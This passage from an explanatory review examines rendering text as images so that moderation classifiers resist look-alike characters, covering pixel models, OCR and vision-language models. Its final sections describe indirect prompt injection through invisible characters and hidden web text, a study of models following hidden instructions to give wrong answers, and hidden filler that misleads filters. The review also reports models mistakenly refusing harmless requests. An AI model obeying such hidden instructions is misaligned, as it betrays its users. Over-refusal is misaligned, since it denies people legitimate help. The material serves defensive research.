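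The inequality predicts the Russian result. The result for swapped letters is more surprising, because swapping letters changes the picture. To check whether the overlap between slices was responsible, Salesky and colleagues gave a model overlapping groups of three characters as text instead of pictures. With about half the German words altered, this model scored 10.8, the token version 13.1 and the pixel version 29.4. A group of characters that never occurred in training has no useful embedding, but a new slice still resembles slices that did occur. Pictures therefore help with misspellings as well as look-alikes, although scrambling the inner letters halved the pixel model's score and barely affected comprehension among Warrington's readers.

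Both versions failed almost completely when digits replaced letters throughout, as in "M4T3R14L", although people read such text well. Salesky and colleagues point out that in many fonts a 4 looks no more like an "a" than a 7 looks like a "z". Readers also rely on convention and know that a digit inside a word probably stands for a letter. The pixel version still led by more than 5 points when up to 30% of the words contained digits, perhaps because the intact words provided enough context.

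The table compares the pixel version with a token version that has no protection against altered text, which makes the pixel advantage look larger than a moderator should expect. Salesky and colleagues also tried running a spellchecker first, which raised the token version's score on French with swapped letters from 2.4 to 23.8, slightly above the pixel version's 22.0 without a spellchecker. On Russian with look-alike letters, the spellchecker only raised the score from 1.6 to 2.1, but spellcheckers aren't designed for that problem. A lookup table that changed the Latin letters back to Cyrillic would probably have restored most of the sentences, as Mady and colleagues' table did for English.

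Better training also narrows the gap. When Salesky and colleagues trained the token version on randomly varied splits, much as Steger and colleagues did later, its score on clean Russian rose to 26.7. It then beat the pixel version when 10% of words were altered, but did worse when more were. The two versions scored much closer together on text with naturally occurring errors. On French Reddit comments, the pixel version scored 26.3 and the token version 26.4. The scores were 20.4 and 18.2 on German Reddit comments, and 10.5 and 9.9 on Russian patents, which contain some stray Latin letters.

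### PIXEL and BERT

Rust and colleagues tested PIXEL on two tasks with altered English: labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With look-alike characters from the Unicode Consortium's table, PIXEL's accuracy at labelling words stayed above 92%, while BERT's fell to 38%. Most other alterations, such as typing errors and missing vowels, had little effect on either model's labelling. On the sentence task both models lost accuracy, but PIXEL generally lost less when many words were altered.

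The researchers included altered text in both the finetuning and the tests, so these results don't show how PIXEL would handle a kind of alteration absent from its training. Rust and colleagues warn that its robustness may depend on finetuning. BERT was finetuned the same way and still did badly, probably because its tokenizer replaces any word it can't build from its vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker. Many current tokenizers fall back on bytes instead, which preserve the information, so the 38% figure is a poor guide to how a modern token-based classifier would perform.

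The word-labelling task also suited PIXEL. For that task, the renderer starts each word on a new patch, so a wide substitute letter can't shift the words after it. In the sentence task, the text runs continuously, which may be one reason PIXEL lost more accuracy there.

PIXEL was weaker than BERT on ordinary English, averaging 74.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with BERT's 80.0. It correctly classified 89.6% of film reviews as positive or negative, while BERT correctly classified 92.6%. If the same gap held in moderation and one message in a hundred were altered, PIXEL's three extra errors per hundred normal messages would outnumber the errors it could prevent on altered ones. A platform might still accept that if the altered messages were much more harmful.

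PIXEL did far better than BERT in scripts that BERT's vocabulary barely covers. After finetuning in each language, PIXEL labelled 94.2% of Korean words correctly, compared with 60.0% for BERT. In Coptic, the figures were 96.0% and 26.5%. BERT learned almost entirely from English, so a multilingual tokenizer would reduce the difference. But PIXEL learned from nearly the same English text and adapted to the new scripts without anyone extending a vocabulary.

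The same approach works for speech. In *Pixel-TTS*, Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) built a program that draws each character on its own 16-by-16 patch and reads the text aloud. When speech-recognition software transcribed the English speech, the word error rate (roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words) was 2.28% for the pixel version and 2.53% for a similar program that used ordinary character codes. They also report that the pixel version handled look-alike characters and digits in place of letters better.

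The researchers then tested both programs on German, which neither had been trained on. The test sentences contained 62 characters that were missing from the training text, and the ordinary program often treated these as blanks. The pixel version had a lower error rate, 66.5% compared with 71.5%, but both results are poor. The new characters made up only about 1.5% of the text, so most of the errors probably came from the lack of training in German pronunciation. Drawing an unfamiliar letter lets a model connect it with similar shapes, but that may not be enough to work out how the language uses the letter.

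### Using an existing vision-language model

PIXEL had to learn both reading and language from pixels. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, have already learned much of both. *See the Text* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called SeeTok and tests it mainly on Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which has about 3 billion parameters.

SeeTok draws the text in letters 7 pixels high and cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch holds about as much English as 1.1 of the model's normal tokens. The model's image encoder processes the patches, and a small network then merges every four neighbouring ones into one visual token, so the language model receives 4.43 times fewer tokens than it would with ordinary text. On a set of trivia questions, this cut computation by 70.5% and the time to answer from 5.02 to 3.34 seconds.

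The saving is larger in languages that ordinary tokenizers break into many pieces. Georgian takes 8.33 text tokens per word, and SeeTok reduces the token count by a factor of 13. A classifier using this method would avoid some of the fragmentation that makes harmless text in less common languages appear suspicious under a filter based on token length.

The original model could recognise words in an image but was poor at following instructions written there, so Xing and colleagues finetuned it on 658,000 training examples rendered as images. The finetuned model, SeeTok, averaged 37.8 on five sets of questions given as images, compared with 37.3 for the original model given ordinary text. The averages are close only because of one set, which asks for the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. SeeTok scored 44.4 on that set and the original model scored 28.8. On the other four sets,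 the original model led by an average of 39.4 to 36.1, even though it had received no extra training.

To test robustness, Xing and colleagues altered the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in three ways:

- **Characters:** they shuffled letters within words, or inserted and deleted some at random.
- **Appearance:** they replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of Latin letters with similar shapes, such as ê for e.
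- **Words:** they deleted words or replaced them with synonyms, again at rates of 20%, 40% and 60%.

SeeTok lost less accuracy than the text version under all three kinds of alteration, but it also started closer to chance. On unaltered questions, SeeTok scored 52.5% and the text version scored 61.9%, while guessing among four answers would give 25%. The text version could therefore lose 9 points more than SeeTok and still answer as many altered questions correctly.

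SeeTok also lost less accuracy when words were missing. Drawing a sentence as a picture shouldn't make it easier to understand without those words, so part of SeeTok's advantage may reflect its lower starting score. The test of changes in appearance was also fairly easy if ê is typical of the characters used, since Eger's readers had almost no trouble with accents. A moderator would learn more from the accuracy that remains after each alteration than from the size of the loss.

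### Fonts and word boundaries

PIXEL's performance depends on the font. Rust and colleagues finetuned it on film reviews drawn in different fonts, and its accuracy fell from 89.6% in its original font to 84.2% in Noto Serif, a font most readers would hardly notice as different. It still reached 72.9% in a font that replaces every letter with a picture of an animal or object. The smaller loss in Noto Serif matters more to a moderator, because people couldn't read the picture font without a key. Even changing the software that draws the text can hurt performance if the model isn't finetuned on the new pictures.

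A platform can avoid much of this problem by drawing every message in the font the model learned. But some characters, such as mathematical bold or script letters, have a style built into their code points, so they look like a different font whatever the platform chooses. A rare character may also have to come from a fallback font. SeeTok seems less sensitive to changes of font. Its image encoder had already processed a great variety of printed text before SeeTok's training began. Xing and colleagues trained SeeTok on Noto Sans and tested it in Arial and Georgia, and its MMLU score stayed between 52.4% and 52.9%. All three are ordinary fonts, however, and decorative letters would be a harder test.

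Another design avoids patches that cut through words, but it depends on knowing where the words begin and end. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) built a pixel model that generates text. A normal tokenizer splits the input, and the program looks up a small picture of each token in a table drawn in advance. The model processes these pictures and predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 32,001, as a standard language model does.

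Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the correct next token likely. They replaced characters at random in English passages:

| Characters replaced | Token model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 269 | 139 |
| 10% | 18,581 | 185 |
| 30% | 63,840 | 311 |
| 50% | 79,457 | 485 |

The pixel model's scores are based on the assumption that the altered sentence splits into the same tokens as the clean one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the alteration usually changes the split. A tokenizer might cut "rеfund" into "r", "е" and "fund", and the program would draw three pictures instead of one. The program also enlarges short tokens to fill the space, so the single letters would be much bigger than in the picture of the whole word. The experiment shows that an altered word's picture stays close to the original when the word's boundaries are already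 known. It doesn't measure how the complete system would handle altered text, which Yang and colleagues leave for future work.

PIXEL and SeeTok don't have this weakness, because they draw the raw string as an image before dividing it. This is a strong reason to prefer their design for a filter that must accept whatever people type.

### Random noise and a deliberate adversary

Nearly all these experiments altered text at random. Somebody trying to get past a filter chooses the alterations. Let A(s) be the set of altered versions of a message s that people would still read as s, and let miss(s′) be 1 if the classifier passes the version s′ and 0 if it catches it. Then

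random noise measures the average of miss(s′) over versions drawn from A(s),

a deliberate adversary needs the maximum of miss(s′) over A(s).

If a classifier catches 99% of the versions, its average error is 0.01, but its maximum error is 1. Someone who made 100 independent random attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one version through. A platform can reduce that chance by limiting repeated attempts, but a good average score doesn't protect it against a person who has found one version that works.

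Random noise is also equally likely to alter any word. When it alters 10% of the words in a threat, the most threatening word has a 90% chance of staying intact, and a classifier may need only that word to detect the threat. An adversary would alter that word first. Deliberate changes can have a much larger effect than random ones even when the text looks unchanged. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, token sequences chosen by a search led to far more unsafe answers than random sequences did.

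Pixel models may be no safer against an automated search for changes to a message that fool the classifier. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for people to notice can make image classifiers fail. An adversary has less freedom with text than with a photograph, because the adversary chooses only the characters and the platform's renderer determines the pixels. But Unicode offers many shapes to choose from, and later layers of the model can magnify the differences between them. Measuring the risk would require running such a search against a pixel model and having human readers check that the altered messages remain legible.

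### From recognising words to judging harm

In these experiments, none of the five systems was trained or tested as a safety classifier. The tasks were translation, speech, grammar, general knowledge and the sentiment of film reviews. Salesky and colleagues mention spam detection, but only as a possible future use. The experiments therefore don't measure how often such systems would miss harmful messages or flag harmless ones.

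The closest evidence comes from Eger and colleagues' pixel-based defence, which was no better than simply replacing unusual characters for detecting toxic comments. Detecting them may depend heavily on a few offensive words, which replacement can restore. A pixel model might help more in detecting fraud or veiled threats, where the whole message matters, but PIXEL's weaker handling of meaning could also reduce its accuracy most in those cases.

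A fair test would train a pixel classifier and a token classifier on the same labelled messages. The token classifier should have a table of look-alike characters and altered training examples, since a real platform could easily add both. Researchers would set both classifiers to the same false alarm rate on normal messages, then compare how many altered messages each one misses, including alterations found by deliberately searching for ones that evade it. They would also need to test harmless messages with dialect spellings, mixed scripts and decorative letters. Pixel models might do especially well on those, because text that looks almost normal gives them an almost normal input, but translation scores don't measure how many false alarms that would prevent.

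## Rendering the text and reading the picture

A platform can judge a message by its appearance without training a pixel language model. It can render the message as users will see it and give the picture to existing software that reads images. One option is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture back into a string for an ordinary text classifier to judge. The other is a vision-language model, which classifies the message as harmful or harmless directly from the picture.

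Let D(s) be the picture of a string s, O the OCR program, T the text classifier and M the vision-language model. The verdict is then

T(O(D(s))) with OCR, or M(D(s)) with a vision-language model.

Both depend on s only through its picture, so the two spellings of "refund" get the same verdict in any font that draws them identically.

With OCR, a platform can keep its existing classifier, and moderators who review a decision have a transcript to check. But any mistakes in that transcript become part of the classifier's input. An OCR program that reads each character correctly 99% of the time gets a six-letter word right about 94% of the time (0.99⁶) and makes 1.5 errors on average in a 150-character message.

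Companies already do something similar with uploaded pictures. Microsoft describes organisations that extract the text from images and run it through their own moderation systems before the images reach a language model. One of Microsoft's moderation services has a setting to analyse the detected text together with the image. A platform could use the same tools on a typed message by first rendering it as an image.

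### An early test of OCR as a defence

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on altered text that looks normal to people. Some alterations used look-alike or invisible characters. Others used the Unicode control characters that set text direction, which exist because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. These characters can make the order on the screen differ from the order in the string. In one example, the screen showed the account number 1234 but the string contained 4321, and a translation program used 4321. The paper also studied control characters such as backspace, which can make software erase a letter from the display while the letter remains in the string.

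The researchers took 500 English sentences for each kind of alteration, all changed to mislead an English-to-French translation program. They applied the control characters, drew each sentence as an image and transcribed it with Tesseract, an OCR program they had trained on the font they used. They then gave the transcript to the translation program, which needed no retraining.

Rendering the text as a picture and reading it with Tesseract, an OCR program, stopped every alteration that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, because none of these changes how the text looks. It also stopped most of the look-alikes, but Tesseract misread unusual characters more often than ordinary ones, so the defence weakened as the number of look-alikes grew. On unaltered sentences, OCR errors lowered the translation score by 6.2%.

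Like PIXEL's lower accuracy on ordinary English, that loss would affect every message. OCR has since improved, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't convert directly into misses or false alarms, because a translation program has to translate every word, while a classifier may reach the right verdict even if a few are misread. Boucher and colleagues also point out that a good table of look-alikes would work about as well as OCR for those characters, though they thought compiling one would be daunting.

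### Layout, emphasis and colour

A plain string records which characters a message contains and in what order. Their size, colour and position, which can change what a reader understands, come from formatting codes and the program that displays them. A shop's sign that says "Refunds are not available" means the opposite if somebody has crossed out "not". "I never said she took it" implies that somebody else did if "she" is in italics. In a price list, the columns show which price belongs to which product. A fake refund notice may persuade people mainly because it has a bank's colours and a large official-looking heading.

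An OCR transcript usually discards this information again. It would contain "Refunds are not available" whether or not the sign had a line through "not". A vision-language model can detect the line, so it's the better choice when presentation matters. But a picture doesn't contain the web address behind a button, which may be the best evidence that a refund notice is fake.

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, found that typographic presentation can hide harmful content from moderation systems while leaving it recognisable to most readers. Human recognition was above 86%, while thirteen moderation systems detected less than 1% of the content. Giving a classifier an image of the rendered text would supply the missing cues, but the classifier would still have to read the image and judge it as well as it judges text.

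### The same question as text and as a picture

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, measured how much vision-language models lose when their input is a picture of text. They tested seven models on seven benchmarks: general knowledge, school science, graduate-level science, school mathematics, programming, and questions about research papers and Wikipedia articles. They presented the questions in five ways:

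1. The model receives everything as text.
2. The model receives everything, including the instructions, as a picture.
3. The question is a picture and the instructions are text.
4. The model receives the picture and a request to write out its text, then solve the problem in the same answer.
5. The model only transcribes the picture, then receives its own transcript as a new text question.

The mathematics problems produced some of the largest differences. The table gives the share that each model solved.

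| Model | Text | Picture | Transcript in a second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 55.1% |

Three models did as well with pictures as with text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63 percentage points lower with pictures but recovered the loss when it answered from its own transcript, so it must have been able to read the problems. Transcribing first lowered GPT-5.2's score by nearly 28 points, so it doesn't help every model. Small changes in presentation also mattered. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 95% of the problems when the whole input was a picture, but only 4.5% when the instructions were text and the problem was a picture.

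The losses were usually smaller on other subjects. In general knowledge, six of the seven models did better with text, by margins ranging from less than 1 point to 26 points. With research papers, all five models tested did better with images of the original pages. GPT-5.2 answered 77.3% of those questions correctly from the images and 51.9% from text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many real documents in training and few of the plain text images that researchers generate for tests. That doesn't explain why five of six models did worse with screenshots of Wikipedia than with its text.

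Rendering style alone changed accuracy by up to 38 points. The researchers compared their default font with inverted colours, a fixed-width font and a handwriting font, and only handwriting lowered accuracy on average. Yet when two of the models transcribed the handwriting, they got at most 6.1% of the words wrong, and their transcription errors did not predict which questions they answered incorrectly. Most models also tolerated images at half the original resolution but did much worse below that.

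If the models could read the pictures, something else must have lowered their scores. Sun and colleagues found that most models gave answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the question was a picture. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 617 characters in response to text and 32 in response to a picture. With pictures, it skipped the working and guessed the result. The researchers sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type, using GPT-5.2 to propose the categories and people to review them. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the mistakes with pictures and 11.1% with text, while the shares for faulty knowledge and faulty logic hardly changed.

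To restore the missing reasoning, the researchers had each model solve problems as text, kept the correct solutions, and trained the model to write those solutions when given the problems as pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictures of mathematics problems rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. Training only the part of the model that processes images raised it to 85.3%, while training only the language part achieved the full gain. This supports the view that the model went wrong mostly after reading the problem. Training can also close the gap in simpler tasks. Xing and colleagues found that SeeTok raised a model's accuracy on pictures of trivia questions from 53.5% to 59.7%, just above its 58.9% on text.

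None of the seven benchmarks tested whether a model recognises harm. Shorter reasoning would probably matter most for a classifier that has to apply a long written policy or work out a veiled threat, and least for one that outputs a label without reasoning. A developer can check for this problem by giving a model the same messages as text and as pictures, then comparing its verdicts and the length of its reasoning.

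### Whether refusals survive the change

The closest evidence on safety comes from chatbots that refuse harmful requests. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 472 harmful requests. In one condition, the model received the request as text. In another, it received a picture of the written request, along with a neutral sentence asking for the steps of the activity in the image.

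Averaged over the ten models, refusals fell only from 92.6% to 87.5%. They fell most for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from 79.2% to 61.7%, while Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often when the request was a picture. The neutral sentence also changed the wording of the request, so the picture may not account for the whole difference.

The models responded less consistently to photographs and other images of harmful scenes. With the same neutral sentence, they refused between 10% and 93% of the time, compared with 62% to 100% for pictures of harmful text. Li and colleagues traced much of this difference to a few neurons, the individual units of a neural network. An average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, strongly influenced refusals of harmful text, and switching them off also reduced refusals when the input included an image. The researchers found no comparably small group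 for harmful images. A model that reads words in a picture seems to apply its safety training on text, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge rendered messages.

However, refusing a request is different from making a moderation decision. When the researchers paired a picture of harmful text with an unrelated harmless question, the models refused between 11% and 60% of the time. A chatbot that ignores the picture and answers the question may have done nothing wrong, but a moderator would want the picture flagged.

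Written instructions can also have less effect when a request is a picture of text. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) told the model LLaVA-CoT that the next request was harmful and that it should refuse. This reduced the share of requests it answered harmfully from 55.6% to zero when they were text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when they were pictures of text. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the model doesn't use its usual reasoning mode without an image. Still, a moderator who gives a vision-language model a written policy should check that the model applies it to pictures too.

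Further training can make a model safer but also make it refuse many more harmless inputs. Before safety training, LLaVA-CoT responded harmfully to 58.1% of attacks and refused 30.7% of harmless inputs that contained something sensitive, such as a picture of a basketball game with the instruction "Shoot!!" An existing method, which trains the model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, cut harmful responses to 2.8% but raised mistaken refusals to 71.7%.

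Yousaf and colleagues instead had LLaVA-CoT produce its own training examples in three steps. The model wrote initial reasoning, revised it with guidance about the harm involved, and then wrote a final answer with separate guidance about the decision. This improved on the older method. Harmful responses fell to 1.7% and mistaken refusals also fell, but the model still refused 55.9% of these harmless inputs.

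### What a blank picture does

Adding a blank picture to a request can change a model's decisions. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless requests that sounded risky and 655 harmful ones. It tested 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge distinguishes two groups from how readily the judge says yes. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

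d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The separation d′ is high if the model refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. The threshold c is low if the model refuses many of both.

For example, the blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 40.0% to 74.1% of harmless requests and from 90.1% to 96.8% of harmful ones. The model's threshold c fell from −0.52 to −1.25, a large move towards refusing. Its separation of harmful from harmless requests, d′, also fell, from about 1.54 to 1.21, so the extra refusals did not come from distinguishing the two more accurately.

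The blank white image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven more lenient. In an older model, a version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%. A photograph had much the same effect as the blank image in most settings. Neutral text with the same number of tokens as the image usually had much less effect or shifted the threshold the other way, so input length doesn't explain the shift.

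Zhang and colleagues also located the effect inside some of the models. These models process their input from left to right, so an image placed after a request can't change how the model represents the request. Refusals still shifted, so the image must have acted on a later step. In four of the five models tested, the shift shrank or disappeared when the researchers stopped later positions from using information from the image.

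Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request, not the image, and Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li's were plainly harmful, and most models already refused nearly all of them, so refusals had little room to rise. Both teams found that a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests by only about 1.5 points, from roughly 97%. Only Zhang's team also tested harmless requests that sounded risky, and the model's refusals of these rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. The text can be the main influence in clear cases while a picture still changes the verdict in many borderline ones, where moderators most need a classifier's help.

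The experiment attached an empty picture to a text request rather than rendering the request itself as a picture. It still suggests that a platform should not set a classifier's threshold on text and then use the same threshold for pictures. The platform would need to reset the threshold using rendered messages that people have already labelled. Resetting it can correct a shift in c but not a loss of separation, which Zhang and colleagues found in eight of the 22 settings.

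### How a picture reader makes mistakes

Many newer OCR programs contain a language model, which helps them guess unclear words. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how much one of these programs, DeepSeek-OCR, relies on guessing. DeepSeek-OCR compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens, and a language model turns those tokens back into text. The researchers created pages of normal English and pages of random letters, and measured how accurately the program transcribed each. They also tested PaddleOCR-v5, an older type of program that recognises characters in a separate step.

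| OCR program | Normal English | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, fewest visual tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, more visual tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, most visual tokens tested | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

DeepSeek-OCR did better than PaddleOCR on normal English when it had enough visual tokens, but much worse on text without familiar words. Several other programs that go directly from image to text lost 51 to 60 points on random letters. But another program with PaddleOCR's older design read less than 10% of the random text because it wrongly treated the whole page as a single piece of writing.

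An OCR program that guesses at words can help a moderator by repairing misspellings such as "refnud", which a table of look-alike characters would miss. DeepSeek-OCR, for example, transcribed "ayreadl" as "already", as most people would. But it also turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected", and changed the clearly printed word "Squeaker" to "Square". The transcript doesn't mark these changes, so the classifier that receives it can't tell a correct repair from a wrong guess. Names, slang and words from less common languages are probably at most risk, because a language model assigns them lower probabilities.

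Machines struggle to read some pictures of text that people read easily. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 383 real images of this kind, including damaged photographs, rotated text and handwriting. It kept only passages that two people had transcribed identically, then asked models questions about the text. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 45.2% correctly.

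Earlier defences let a model enlarge, turn or crop an image and process it again, which takes extra time on every picture. Cao and colleagues moved this work into training. One copy of the model received the correct answer and a version of the image with more readable text, and a second copy learned to match the first copy's predictions from the original image alone. After further training with rewards for finding and reading the right text, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 57.1%. On a separate set of difficult images, it rose only from 13.3% to 17.1%, so the model probably learned to handle particular kinds of difficulty more than difficult text in general.

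Barely visible pixel changes can mislead OCR, as they can other image classifiers. OCR programs combine evidence from many pixels, so small changes that all favour the same wrong letter can add up to a misreading. *TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that redraws the image before the OCR program reads it. The first of its two networks compresses and reconstructs the image, which removes much of the fine detail where such changes lie. The second adjusts the result to look more like the images the OCR program was trained on.

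The defence raised the reading program's F1 score from 4% to 75% on handwritten digits and from 34% to 69% on handwritten letters, against the strongest changes that Kumar and colleagues tried. Even the improved scores would be too low for transcribing messages, and recognising one character at a time is easier than reading a whole page. Kumar and colleagues warn that several earlier defences of this kind failed almost completely once an adversary took them into account.

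A sender has far less control over the image when the platform renders the message itself, so results on photographs and altered images probably overstate the risk for rendered text.

### Which picture to judge

So far D(s) has stood for a single picture, but a message can look different to each recipient. Apple, Google and Microsoft supply different fonts and text layout software. The columns of a table lined up with spaces no longer align in a font with letters of varying width, and pale text that is easy to read in an app's dark theme may be faint in its light theme. People can also enlarge the text, which changes where the lines break.

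A platform that knows how its users see messages could weight the versions by their share of the audience. If a share wᵣ of recipients sees rendering r, and h is 1 for a picture that a reader would find harmful and 0 otherwise, then

reach(s) = Σᵣ wᵣ · h(Dᵣ(s))

is the share of recipients who receive a harmful message. As with a threat that only some people can decipher, a platform may want to act on a small value.

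The simplest way to do so is to draw several versions of each message and flag the message if the classifier flags any of them. This can raise the false alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures and the platform draws four versions of each message, the total stays at 0.5% if the errors always fall on the same messages and rises to 2% if they never do. Most messages look nearly the same in every version, so the true rate would probably be closer to 0.5%, but a platform would have to measure it.

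The version users see may also differ from the one the classifier reads best. Rust and colleagues' PIXEL lost accuracy when the font changed slightly, and most of Sun's models did worse with handwriting. A platform could draw every message in one plain font that the classifier reads well, but it would lose the styling and layout that might have been the reason for using a picture. It could also draw both versions, which would double the work.

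Developers must also decide how to fit long messages into pictures, since vision models often accept only images of a fixed size. If a program splits the text among several pictures, it may cut a word in half. *When Vision Fails* (2023) points out that this deprives the model of the neighbouring letters it uses to recognise the word. Shrinking the text to fit a single picture can make it too small to read. The paper recommends that developers publish their rendering method along with the model, since the font, text size and division into pictures all affect the results. Safety test results may therefore not hold after a font update.

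### The cost at scale

Drawing a short message as a picture takes little computation, but reading the picture takes more. If a platform handled a billion messages a day and each needed 50 milliseconds of processing, the work would occupy about 580 processors around the clock. Long documents take more processing. Sun and colleagues left out the separate transcription step for research papers because running OCR on them would have cost too much. Liang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-OCR failed altogether on texts of roughly 8,000 to 10,500 tokens, so a platform would have to split texts of that length.

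Rendering text as pictures can also save computation, since SeeTok needed far fewer visual tokens than text tokens. But using fewer tokens may reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-OCR made more errors and relied more on guessing when it had fewer visual tokens, though its transcripts of ordinary English could still look convincing. A developer who tested only ordinary messages might therefore choose a setting with too few visual tokens to read unusual messages correctly.

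A platform could reduce the computation by storing verdicts, since spammers often send the same message thousands of times and it would need to be rendered only once. The platform could also render only messages that contain mixed scripts, rare characters or formatting. If these made up 1% of all messages, it would need about six processors instead of 580. The rule would have to cover layout as well as unusual characters, because the meaning of a message can depend on its appearance even when all its letters are ordinary.

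## Text the machine reads and the reader never sees

A rendered image of a message contains only what appears on screen, but a language model may receive much more. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to summarise a shop's refund policy, and the page contains a hidden sentence telling the assistant to recommend the shop. The assistant receives that sentence, while the customer and any classifier that works from the rendered image get only an ordinary refund policy.

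Hidden text poses the strongest objection to judging text by what a person would perceive, because a better image reader can't overcome it. Let s be the visible policy and s + h the same policy with the hidden sentence h added. Both produce the same picture, D(s + h) = D(s), so a classifier that depends only on the picture must classify them the same way.

### How text goes unseen

Some hidden text consists of invisible characters. Sequences of them can encode words, as dots and dashes do in Morse code. These characters are part of the string, so they often survive when someone copies the text into another program.

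Formatting can also hide text written in ordinary letters. A web page or PDF can contain words in the background colour, in tiny print or behind a picture. Web pages also contain text that browsers don't display, such as programmers' comments and descriptions meant for search engines. A program that extracts text for a language model may pick up any of this.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two smaller databases for phrases that people use to redirect AI systems. After checking the matches, they counted 15,387 such instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% were invisible to visitors, mostly because they were in places that browsers don't display. Roughly 4,000 instructions tried to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content, 3,000 tried to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 tried to manipulate somebody's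 reputation. The true total is probably higher, because the search relied on known phrases.

### Whether models follow invisible instructions

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether models act on invisible characters. Each of 30 trivia questions contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. Graves used two encodings for the hidden text, varied how much the developer's instructions to the model revealed about it, and tested each model with and without a tool for running code. The table shows how often the models gave the hidden answer, averaged over all these variations.

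| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because it let a model write a short program to decode the characters instead of recognising the pattern itself. The models also differed in which encoding they followed. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in one encoding and almost none in the other. The second encoding worked better on Claude Opus 4.

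These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page. In three of the four conditions, the developer's instructions mentioned the hidden text and usually explained how to decode it. When the instructions gave no hint, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time without the tool and at most 11% of the time with it. Somebody who controls only a web page can't normally add a hint to the developer's instructions, although Graves notes that outsiders' text reaches those instructions in some systems that combine several programs. The hidden instructions were also harmless, and a model that obeyed them might still refuse dangerous ones.

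Graves recommends three defences:

- Remove suspicious sequences of invisible characters before the text reaches the model, ideally in the tokenizer.
- Watch for a model that starts writing code to decode invisible characters.
- Train models not to follow instructions that they have decoded from hidden text.

### Hidden filler that misleads a filter

In email, senders often hide text for the opposite purpose. Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls this "hidden text salting". In January 2025 it described a phishing email impersonating the American retailer Harbor Freight. The visible text was English, but hidden French words led Microsoft's filter to label the message as French. Other senders put invisible characters between the letters of a bank's name, so that a filter searching for the name doesn't find it.

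Hidden filler can mislead language models too. In Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a follow-up later that year, GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a phishing email as a request for action. After the researchers added hidden text, the model labelled the email as an attempt to schedule a meeting. This was one demonstration on a small model that is now old, so it doesn't show how often the trick works.

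The rendered image is the better view here, because the victim reads only the visible message.

| | Visible text | Hidden text | Recipient at risk | View that reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | harmless | harmful | a language model | the string |
| Hidden filler | harmful | harmless | a person | the picture |

Cisco Talos recommends filtering out hidden text before other checks and also using an email's visual features. That works for a human recipient. If an AI assistant also reads the mailbox, the filter must clean the assistant's copy too. Otherwise the assistant still receives the hidden instruction that was removed before the classifier approved the message.

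### Why deletion is not a full answer

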